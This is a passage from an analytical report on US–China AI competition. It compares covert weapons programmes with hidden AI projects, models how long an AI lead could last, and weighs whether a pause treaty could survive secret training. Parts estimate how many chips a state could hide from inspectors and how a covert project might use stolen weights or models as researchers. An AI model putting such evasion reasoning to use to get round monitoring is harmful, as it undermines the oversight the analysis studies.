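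The most important change for a rival was that inspectors could no longer see Iraq's main effort. American aircraft missed some nuclear facilities in the 1991 Gulf War partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* says the extent of the programme surprised the inspectors who arrived after the war. An attack on a declared AI data centre could likewise shift the work to a project that rivals can't watch.

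### Syria's reactor, found late

Syria began building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help around 2001. Israel and the United States were not sure what it was until 2007. American intelligence agencies were then confident that the building was a reactor, but much less confident that it belonged to a weapons programme.

In 2007, Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. Bush thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or a public justification. Israel attacked alone that September, before the reactor had started operating. Few foreign leaders condemned the raid, and Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

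The raid shows that a state that discovers a project late can still act in time if the project depends on one site that its owner can't easily rebuild. The Belfer Center's brief suggests that a country with little nuclear infrastructure may give up after an attack because starting again would cost too much, while a country that can already produce its own nuclear fuel may try harder to get a bomb. This hypothesis is based on very few cases, but in AI it would put the United States and China in the second group, since both have the people, money and experience to rebuild.

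### Fordow, a plant inside a mountain

Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, French and British leaders announced that they knew of it. The three countries then relied on sanctions and negotiation, which led to a deal in 2015. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and American bombs badly damaged Fordow.

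Before the attacks, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to build a nuclear weapon. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*. Two months of renewed war in 2026 did little further damage to the nuclear programme, and the estimate did not change.

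These estimates start from the moment Iran decides to build a bomb. The attacks therefore added between three and nine months to the time Iran would need, but they could postpone a bomb for much longer if Iran hesitates to start. In Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan*, the Israeli nuclear specialist Ephraim Asculai says the damage may not delay Iran by more than another two or three years. He thinks Iran still has all the people and knowledge it needs, and most of the equipment.

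Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or said where the uranium is. The IAEA believes a little over 200 kilograms of it is in tunnels at Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an independent institute's estimate of 265 to 287 kilograms there.

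The attacks also kept inspectors from seeing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*. Some of the uncertainty predates the attacks, because the agency lost track of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, when the 2015 deal collapsed.

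So far there is no public evidence that Iran has responded as Iraq did. The Korea Times notes that not even Israel accuses Iran of enriching uranium now. But inspectors have so little access that they could easily miss a small secret effort. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has hurried to test munitions that may penetrate deeper than the bombs it used in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026).

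### Iraq in 2003, a war over a programme that had ended

The 1991 war effectively ended Iraq's nuclear programme, according to The National Interest's *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*. Yet in October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted it. Inspectors returned in November and had found no evidence of this by March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded. An American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had not revived the programme.

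Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991, which made them more likely to overestimate those programmes before the 2003 invasion. They were reluctant to trust searches that found nothing, and Iraq's record of deceiving inspectors gave them good reason for suspicion. Saddam also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have banned weapons. The invasion fits Debs and Monteiro's argument that a powerful state may attack a much weaker one on ambiguous evidence.

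### The Soviet biological weapons that outsiders missed

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax from a military site killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk. They didn't learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

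Britain and the United States pressed Soviet leaders in private. They had no realistic military option against a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

This case resembles AI more closely than the nuclear ones do. Laboratories can use much of the same equipment for medicines and weapons, just as data centres can run many kinds of AI work. A small sample of bacteria can also restart production elsewhere, much as a copied file can restart an AI project. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet outsiders knew little about it for well over a decade. That weakens the argument, at least for closed societies, that a project with thousands of workers could not stay secret. But a biological laboratory needs far less electricity and cooling than a large AI site.

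### Why the United States left China alone

President John F. Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would be a serious threat. Fuhrmann writes that Kennedy's government considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy China's nuclear plants, and even attacking the plants with tactical nuclear weapons. In 1963 it also sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, without success. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation.

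China tested a nuclear bomb a month later. American intelligence had found the test site but did not expect a test before the end of the year. It had also expected China to use plutonium, but the bomb contained enriched uranium.

The United States then had to live with a nuclear-armed China, as it had feared. It relied on its own nuclear weapons to deter China, and in 1972 President Richard Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations. An attack in 1964 would have started a conflict to prevent a danger that the United States later managed without one. The case shows that a government can exaggerate how much a rival's new weapon will change the balance of power, though one peaceful outcome can't prove that restraint was the safer choice.

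### How long the secrets lasted

Four of these programmes give a rough idea of how long a weapons programme can stay secret. The dates are approximate because outsiders often suspected something before they understood what they were seeing.

| Programme | Secret work began | Outsiders learned what it was, or how large | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear programme after Osirak | 1981 | 1991 | 10 years |
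| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 years |
| Iran's Fordow plant | About 2006 | 2009, when it became public | 3 years |
| Expanded Soviet biological weapons programme | About 1973 | 1989 | 16 years |

The average is nearly nine years. If the chance of discovery was the same every month, that would mean a chance of about 1% a month. A two-year project would then have about a 20% chance of discovery, compared with 92% at the 10% monthly chance used as an example earlier.

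Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and these are well known partly because they stayed secret for so long. Western intelligence had also found Fordow before it was publicly announced. But the table leaves out any programmes that nobody has discovered. Satellites have improved since most of these programmes began, and a large AI site needs much more power than a small reactor project. Even so, the historical record gives little reason to think that a rival will probably find a secret project within a year or two.

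### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear cases show how governments act on incomplete evidence and how an attack can leave them knowing less. They are a weaker guide to how easily a government could find or stop an AI project.

Enriched uranium is a distinctive material that inspectors can measure. The amount needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same, so a limit set today will still be useful in ten years. AI chips have many ordinary uses, and the number needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a limit on them would soon be out of date.

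Even uranium can go missing, as Iran's stockpile shows, but nobody can copy it the way they can copy a model's weights. In AI, the closest equivalent to a stock of uranium is the supply of chips.

A rival may also reach superintelligence without anything like a nuclear test to reveal it. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet bomb in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. Some American officials doubted the finding until they saw more evidence. The essay also says that nuclear weapons changed world politics almost at once, whereas a powerful AI might take years to have a comparable effect. In that case, a government that discovered a project late might still have time to respond.

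Governments ran the early bomb projects, but private companies do much of the leading work in AI and sometimes publish their models. An attack on one of their data centres would damage ordinary businesses as well as a possible weapons project, which might make leaders hesitate. But civilian status did not protect the Osirak reactor, which France had supplied for peaceful research, or the Iranian power station that Iraq bombed in the 1980s.

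The conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified apply better to an American attack on China than to a Chinese attack on the United States. The two countries fought in Korea and have divergent interests, but only China has an autocratic government. Fuhrmann notes that none of the attacks he found on the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons targeted a democracy. We should therefore be cautious about using the data to predict what a worried Chinese government would do.

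The biggest difference is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, while the targets in these data did not. Some American officials proposed attacking the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, but neither attack took place. Fuhrmann does list one attempt to hit a nuclear facility in a nuclear-armed state, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991. Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition, and the missiles did not come close to the reactor. The United States also held back from attacking China in 1964, before China had any nuclear weapons.

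## How long could a national lead in AI last?

On most tests, the best American AI models of 2026 were about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The United States could keep a lead of that size for many years by developing new capabilities while China caught up with the old ones. But it would have each new capability to itself for only a few months. To extend the lead beyond a year, the United States would probably have to slow the growth of China's computing capacity.

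### The American lead in 2026

Testers usually measure the lead by scoring a new Chinese model and finding how long ago an American model first did as well. Epoch AI has made this comparison for models released since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only skills used in cyberattacks. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later Chinese model.

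Some studies compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI (2026) did this for general capability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an October 2026 result for cyber tasks. This comparison is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, but OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

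| Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Lag | What the tests cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Many benchmarks combined | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average | Many benchmarks combined | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | CAISI |
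| GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Cyber, software, science, mathematics | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | Cyber | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Cyber | Epoch AI |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns against applying these results to other skills or to future models.

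A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the strongest American models badly. It reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment does not estimate how many months this gap represents.

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models only two months older, while CAISI found an eight-month lag. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics contests, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language. A developer can't train for a test it has never seen, which is a good reason to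 give CAISI's figure more weight.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI is a government body with a likely political agenda, and that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap where CAISI finds a growing one. But a comparison on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. It adds that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

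*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, makes the gap sound much smaller, putting it at around 3%, the lowest on record. But two models can score almost the same on an easy test and far apart on a hard one. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%, while on the unpublished software test they scored 42% and 80%. A 3% gap in scores is therefore compatible with a lag of many months.

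### Looking forward, and looking behind closed doors

A backward-looking lag can also understate how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. In Epoch AI's comparison, the best open-weight models were four months behind but 8 points lower on its capability index. The frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a follower improving at that pace would need about seven months to gain 8 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the independent programmer yaroslavvb (2026), gives a similar example from another index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model had scored 60.

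These comparisons leave out any secret state project and any model that only its developer has been able to test. If American companies used their best models internally for four months before releasing them, and Chinese companies released theirs at once, then when the measured lead was seven months, the real lead would be eleven. If only the Chinese companies waited four months, the real lead would be three. Companies in both countries hold models back. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and it did much better on the software test than the company's later public model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Chinese developers also seem to be keeping more of their best work closed.

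### Each country's share of computing

By the figures given earlier, the United States has roughly three-quarters of AI compute and China has 10% to 15%, an American advantage of between five and seven to one. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter export controls would raise that advantage to eleven to one.

These national totals can mislead because no single project has all of a country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written to defend a forecast of the AI race, puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. In its scenario, China combines most of its chips in one national project with 10% of the world total, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. That company would have at most twice the Chinese project's compute, even though the United States as a whole had five times as much as China.

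A count by location also leaves out chips that a company rents abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia, on American chips banned from export to China. American law restricted the sale of those chips but not their use over the internet.

### A formula for the lead

An invented model shows how compute and secrecy combine to produce a lead. It uses four quantities:

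- k is the leader's compute divided by the follower's.
- s is the number of years for which the leader's methods stay secret.
- a is the factor by which better methods multiply the value of compute each year.
- c is the factor by which each country's compute grows each year.

Let the follower's compute be 1 today and the leader's be k, and measure methods relative to the leader's current ones. The leader's effective compute is then k. After t years, the follower will have c^t of compute and methods worth a^(t − s), because it always uses what the leader knew s years earlier. It reaches the leader's present position when

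c^t × a^(t − s) = k

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the lead in years:

Lead = (ln k + s ln a) / (ln c + ln a)

In the formula, c is the follower's growth. The leader's future growth does not appear because the follower is aiming for where the leader is now. As long as the leader's compute grows as fast as the follower's, k stays the same and so does the lead.

At any moment, the leader has k × a^s times as much effective compute as the follower. The table uses k = 10 and c = 5, with c chosen to be close to the recent growth in the compute used to train the largest models. Published estimates of catch-up progress mostly fall within the range covered by the first three rows. The last two rows show the effect of very fast progress.

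| Yearly gain from methods (a) | Lead with no secrecy | Lead with six months' secrecy | Same, but the follower's compute stops growing | Effective-compute gap with six months' secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 10 months | 13 months | 31 months | 17x |
| 10x | 7 months | 11 months | 18 months | 32x |
| 16x | 6 months | 10 months | 16 months | 40x |
| 100x | 4 months | 9 months | 12 months | 100x |
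| 1,000x | 3 months | 8 months | 10 months | 316x |

Faster progress shortens the lead but widens the gap in capability. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, a 17x advantage in effective compute corresponds to slightly less than the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and a 40x advantage to slightly more.

If the follower's compute stops growing, c becomes 1, its logarithm disappears, and the formula simplifies to

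Lead = s + ln k / ln a

The second term is the time the follower needs to make up for its smaller stock of chips through better methods alone. As a rises, that time shrinks towards zero and the lead approaches s, as it also does in the full formula. With extremely fast progress, a follower six months behind on methods would be six months behind overall, however few chips it had.

The frozen lead would also lengthen if the leader kept adding compute. After one year in which only the leader's compute grew fivefold, k would be 50. With methods improving 10x a year, the lead would have risen from 18 months to 26.

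The formula can also be used to estimate s from the length of the lead. If the United States has seven times China's compute, methods improve 10x a year and the lead is seven months, then s is less than two months. If the United States has only five times China's compute, s is three and a half months. So if the model is roughly right, American methods don't stay secret for long. China may also get the same benefit by other means, such as training on the output of American models.

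### Why catching up doesn't end the lead

A follower can reach everything the leader has today and still be behind, because the leader can keep improving in the meantime. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) described two effects of more efficient use of compute: an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which raises the level each developer can reach.

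Suppose training a model with a certain capability takes 100 units of compute, and the leader has 100 units while the follower has 10. If better methods cut the requirement to 10, the follower can train it too (the access effect). But the same methods let the leader do with 100 units what used to take 1,000, so it can train something neither country could have trained before (the performance effect). The leader still has ten times as much compute as the follower.

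A lead therefore gives governments a temporary head start in dealing with each danger. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed systems to fix weaknesses before attackers get equally capable ones.

The performance effect matters less once extra capability stops being useful. If both countries' models could find every serious flaw in a piece of software, a model ten times better would not find any more, so the lead in that skill would be over. Such a ceiling is harder to locate in military planning or scientific research, where each side is trying to outdo the other.

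### What shortens or lengthens the lead

Starting from k = 10, c = 5, a = 10 and six months of secrecy, the formula gives these leads when one thing changes:

| Change | Lead |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| The follower gets new methods at once | 7 months |
| The follower doubles its stock of chips | 8 months |
| Methods stay secret for a year | 14 months |
| The follower's compute grows 2x a year, not 5x | 14 months |
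| The follower's compute stops growing | 18 months |

Publication and job changes probably spread more methods than spying does. AI Futures Project argues that a competitor can learn a lot by reading technical papers, talking to a finished model or hiring the people who built it. It thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Governments could restrict such leaks, but researchers isolated on a military base without phones might quit, and losing good researchers would slow the leading country's own progress.

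A follower that steals a finished model gets the leader's current capability immediately, but not the methods behind it. In the base case, the follower could have trained an equally good model itself 11 months later, so a single theft saves it at most that much time. To stay level, it would have to steal each new model as it appeared.

Distillation requires only access to the stronger model's answers, not a break-in. Anthropic says Chinese developers have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. The FBI and two other American security agencies made a similar accusation on 8 September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

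Some indirect evidence suggests that better methods alone did not close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the capability index. Methods alone would have had to improve by more than 100x a year to produce that reduction in compute, well above even the fastest summary estimate of catch-up progress. Distillation is an obvious possible explanation. However, Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, and OpenAI may not have used its compute very efficiently.

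The leader could make distillation much harder by not selling access to its best models, but it would lose the income. It can also limit suspicious accounts and hide the reasoning behind a model's answers. Tom's Hardware says Anthropic described stronger defences of this kind in October 2026, and cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek was having trouble with such measures.

### How much export controls add

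In the formula, removing some of the follower's chips once extends the lead less than slowing the growth of its compute. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's AI compute, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, removing them all would raise k by half and add only about a month to the lead. Stopping all growth in China's compute would add seven months at once, and more with each year the halt lasted.

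China would have trouble replacing foreign chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, all the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have 4% of the total processing power of those Nvidia produces, and 2% in 2027. American companies also get AI chips designed by Google and Amazon.

Renting chips was long the easiest way for Chinese companies to get around the controls. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to restrict remote use of the chips, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. It also cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed model releases because it has fewer advanced chips. If that is right, the controls are already affecting the pace of Chinese development.

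In response to the common objection that export controls push China to build its own chip industry, Anthropic points out that China was spending heavily on that industry before the controls began, and sees little evidence that Chinese chips will soon rival American and allied ones. AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, or the late 2030s if it becomes strict. The controls might therefore lengthen the lead considerably in a race decided by 2028, but do much less in one that lasts until 2035.

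### Twelve to twenty-four months, or parity?

Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if they stop chip smuggling, restrict China's use of data centres abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and curb distillation. Otherwise, it expects Chinese models to be level or only a few months behind.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because Chinese developers sell cheaper models that compete with its own, and fewer chips and less distillation would make those models worse. Anthropic also gives its range without a calculation, so the formula is a useful check on it.

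If the leading country has the eleven-to-one advantage in compute that Anthropic cites, methods improve tenfold a year, and both countries' compute grows fivefold a year, a 12-month lead would require the leader to keep its methods secret for eight months. A 24-month lead would require more than two years of secrecy, which is hard to believe because the measured lead suggests that secrets last only a few months.

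Controls that changed the growth rates would make the claim more plausible. If China's compute doubled each year while America's grew fivefold, six months of secrecy would produce a lead of 14 months at first, 18 after a year and 22 after two. That is within Anthropic's range. But six months of secrecy is more than the recent lead implies, and the controls would have to work for two years against determined evasion. "Lock in" is also too strong, since the lead would begin to shrink if enforcement weakened.

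AI Futures Project considers compute just as important, but in its scenario China is only three to six months behind through 2028. The scenario assumes that enforcement stays weak and that China pools its chips. If the leading American project had twice the compute of the Chinese one, the formula would give a lead of two months with no secrecy and six months with half a year of secrecy. Whether China pools its chips could therefore matter as much as how many it gets.

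In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured predicts that the US lead over China will soon disappear, because it has already fallen from ten months to four. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, and the lead could keep shrinking without reaching zero. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months on cyber tasks is higher than AISI's lowest figure from July, though the two used different tests.

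Claims of parity also tend to appear just after a Chinese release, when the gap is smallest. Kimi K3 ranked third on one index in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times, because American companies had released newer models. In a later ranking reported by Tom's Hardware, the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, although a change in the scoring had lowered some Chinese results. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow to nine months, but gives no source for the figure.

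In the model, China could reach parity only by making up for its smaller stock of chips with better methods. With k = 10 and a = 10, its methods would have to be a year ahead of America's, and it would have to keep them secret. Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods, which American companies can then use with ten times as many chips. Parity in every field therefore looks unlikely while the difference in compute remains so large. China could still match America in particular skills, or lead in putting AI to use.

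### If AI research automates itself

Recursive self-improvement would make some of the formula's assumptions false. The formula assumes that the yearly gain from methods is constant, but automated research could make it rise. It also assumes that the follower receives every method after the same delay and has enough compute to use it.

The main result would still hold if methods leaked after a fixed delay. The lead in time would approach that delay, but the gap in capability would become enormous. AI Futures Project estimates that a thousandfold increase in research talent, with each AI worker as good as the best human researcher, would speed up progress by 25 times. At that pace, a six-month delay would put a follower more than twelve years of ordinary progress behind. The follower could be helpless during those six months even if it expected to have the same system at the end of them.

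Leaks might also slow down if AI systems do the research, because they don't change employers or talk at conferences, and fewer people would understand the newest methods. But a single theft could take far more.

If methods stopped leaking, the follower would depend on its own research. Suppose the two countries start with equal methods, but the leader improves its methods 100x a year and the follower 10x. Suppose also that the leader has ten times the compute, and that both stocks of chips grow fivefold a year. The lead would be seven months at first, 14 months after one year and 21 months after two. It would keep growing for as long as the leader's methods improved faster than the follower's.

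But the leader might not keep that advantage. If the follower automated its own research after one year and also reached 100x, its lag would immediately fall from 14 months to nine. The leader would still have 100 times as much effective compute then. Anthropic expects compute to widen the lead in methods, since more chips allow more experiments. The size of this effect depends on how much AI research relies on experiments, which remains unsettled.

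### When an attack's delay exceeds the lead

A follower that wants to overtake the leader by sabotage needs to cause a delay longer than the lead. If the lead is seven months, cyber sabotage that delayed the leader by days or weeks would achieve little unless the follower could repeat it. Destroying half the leader's chips might put it a year behind schedule at first, but only five months behind a year later if new chips kept arriving. The follower might therefore pull ahead only temporarily. Overcoming an 18-month lead would require a sustained campaign.

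This assumes that the attack doesn't also slow the follower. A follower that copies the leader's methods would soon run out of new ones to copy if the leader's research stopped. The leader could respond by cutting off the follower's access to chips and models. In the base case above, with a lead of 11 months, an attack that delayed the leader by six months would reduce the lead to five. But if the leader and its allies then stopped all growth in the follower's compute, the lead would be 12 months even after the attack, so the follower would have risked a war and ended up a month further behind.

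A follower may not need to overtake, however. It may only need to catch up before the leader can turn its better AI into lasting power, for example by building weapons or disabling the follower's defences. The delay it needs is the lead minus the time the leader would take to do that. The numbers here are invented:

| Lead | Time the leader needs to exploit it | Delay the follower needs to cause |
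|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12 months | None |
| 7 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 18 months | 5 months | 13 months |

A short lead is therefore less threatening to the follower if the leader can't exploit it in time. If Mazarr is right that new discoveries would take years of testing and construction to affect the balance of power, a seven-month lead gives China little reason to attack. The situation in the second row is more dangerous, because a delay of two months would be enough and a state might hope to cause that with covert sabotage. In the third row, the follower has more to fear but much less chance of preventing it, so it would have to choose between launching a major attack and accepting the outcome.

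Very fast progress makes the dangerous case more likely for the two countries, because a leader with vastly better AI would probably need less time to use it. Governments that hear only that the lead is "seven months" can't tell whether the first row or the second describes their situation.

A leader is more likely to be tempted to strike when its lead is short. Any delay a strike caused would help, since every month the follower loses is a month added to the lead. If the leader has a powerful new system and expects its rival to have one in seven months, a one-year delay would give it 19 months as the only country with the technology. This is the monopoly that Burdette and Demelash consider most likely to lead to war. A leader that expected to stay two years ahead could wait to see what its rival did.

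The two governments may also disagree about how long the lead is. American officials who trust CAISI might think they are eight months ahead, while Chinese officials who believe the 3% figure might think they are almost level. Thinking so would give China less reason to attack out of fear. If American officials also came to think China was almost level, they might become more willing to strike, especially if they suspected that China had better models at a site they couldn't see.

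## Could an agreement hold if one side might train in secret?

An agreement to slow AI development could hold if the other parties would probably find and stop a secret project before it gave its owner a decisive advantage. AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of success under the deal that AI Futures Project proposes. That estimate depends heavily on how much a chip shortage slows research, and it would not apply to a deal that stopped the world's computing capacity from growing.

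### When cheating is a bad bet

A small chance of success can still tempt a government if the prize is large enough. Suppose that s is the chance that a secret project succeeds before anyone stops it, G is what its owner would gain, d is the chance that others catch it first, and C is what the owner would then lose. Cheating is a bad bet if

sG < dC

If s is 8% and d is 70%, cheating is worthwhile only if G is more than 8.75 times C. (In the remaining 22% of cases, the project fails undetected.) Leaders who expect superintelligence to bring lasting control over their rivals might put G that high, but those who fear losing control of the superintelligence would put it much lower.

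The loss depends on how the other parties respond. An attack would probably cause only a delay, and it could miss the hidden site. The other parties could also leave the agreement and start racing again. That threat should work best against a country with few chips, which would expect to lose the race.

### Why a pause helps a hidden project

In an open race, a project with few chips tends to fall further behind every year. During a pause, its rivals stop advancing, so any progress it makes narrows the gap or puts it ahead.

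If the leading developers stop one year's work short of a dangerous capability, a hidden project that starts level with them and works at a tenth of their former pace would reach it in ten years. At a third of their pace, it would take three years. In general, if the developers stop M years' work short and the hidden project works at a fraction v of their pace, the other parties have M/v years to find it or to finish whatever they paused to do. Negotiators can lengthen that time by setting an earlier stopping point, which raises M, or by limiting hidden projects' access to chips and ideas, which lowers v.

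### How many chips could a cheating state keep?

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains the terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could inspect.

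The group then estimates how many chips China could keep back without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China began diverting them a year before the deal. It assumes that both governments do their jobs well. Its 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, and the median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In the discussion of a follow-up post on *Plan A*, the group adds that this number does not yet account for the chance of detection.

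In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. The hidden project has 0.25% of the total, while the median estimate of 1.5 million would be 0.75%. Alexander says inspectors could find 98.5% of chips, which would leave 1.5% hidden. That is twice the median and close to the top of the range.

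These shares look small compared with today's uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound of a million unaccounted-for chips is about 5% of the current world stock. But the same million would be 0.5% of a stock of 200 million. Most of the chips that matter in 2029 don't exist yet, and governments could track them from the factory onward.

Half a million H100-equivalents would still be hard to hide. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, they would draw about 220 megawatts, far more than one building could use without attracting attention. Spreading them over 22 sites of 10 megawatts would make each site harder to recognise but give rivals more chances to find one.

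### A year's work in fourteen years

AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. According to a reply on the group's behalf under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the same relationship holds for a thirtyfold cut, the hidden project's intelligence explosion would be about 14 times slower (6^1.48), or about 6 to 22 times slower using the ends of the 80% range.

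One reader of *AI 2040* worked out that the hidden project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, and was puzzled because the branch where nobody slows down gets there in 2031, about a year after the deal would have begun. The hidden project moves at a fourteenth of the normal pace, so that one year of work would take it about 14 years.

The table combines these times with a monthly chance of discovery. The 1% rate is a rough estimate based on four past weapons programmes, and the 3% rate is an invented example of better monitoring.

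| Slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute | Years the hidden project needs for one year's work | Chance it stays hidden at 1% a month | Chance it stays hidden at 3% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| 6x | 14 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 8x | 22 | 7% | 0.03% |

The group's estimate of less than 10% is plausible if its central estimate of the slowdown is right, since the project would also have to get through the period of chip diversion undetected. If the slowdown is only 3.5x, monitoring would have to be much better than it has been historically for the estimate to hold. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI researchers can make up for missing experiments, which economists have not settled.

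Members of the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They attribute most of their doubt about the slowdown to the current rate of software progress, for which published estimates vary very widely.

A hidden project could also benefit from legal AI models by stealing their weights, learning from their answers, or secretly using them as researchers. The group expects monitoring to make secret use as researchers very hard, but it is less sure about theft. In the scenario, the two governments soon become confident that they can protect the weights, but in reality they might have to stay paused until they had that confidence.

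### Let computing grow, or cap it

A hidden project can copy published ideas but not chips, so Plan A lets declared computing grow quickly while regulators slow the improvement of algorithms. Companies would have to publish their research, which would make unsafe work easier to spot and give them less reason to spend money on discoveries that competitors could use at once.

The treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/500 of the computing xAI used for Grok 4. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

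| | Plan A | MIRI's proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | Keep growing in number at inspected sites | Stay under monitoring, with a limit on each training run |
| Better algorithms | Regulators slow them, and companies publish them | The law bans dangerous research |
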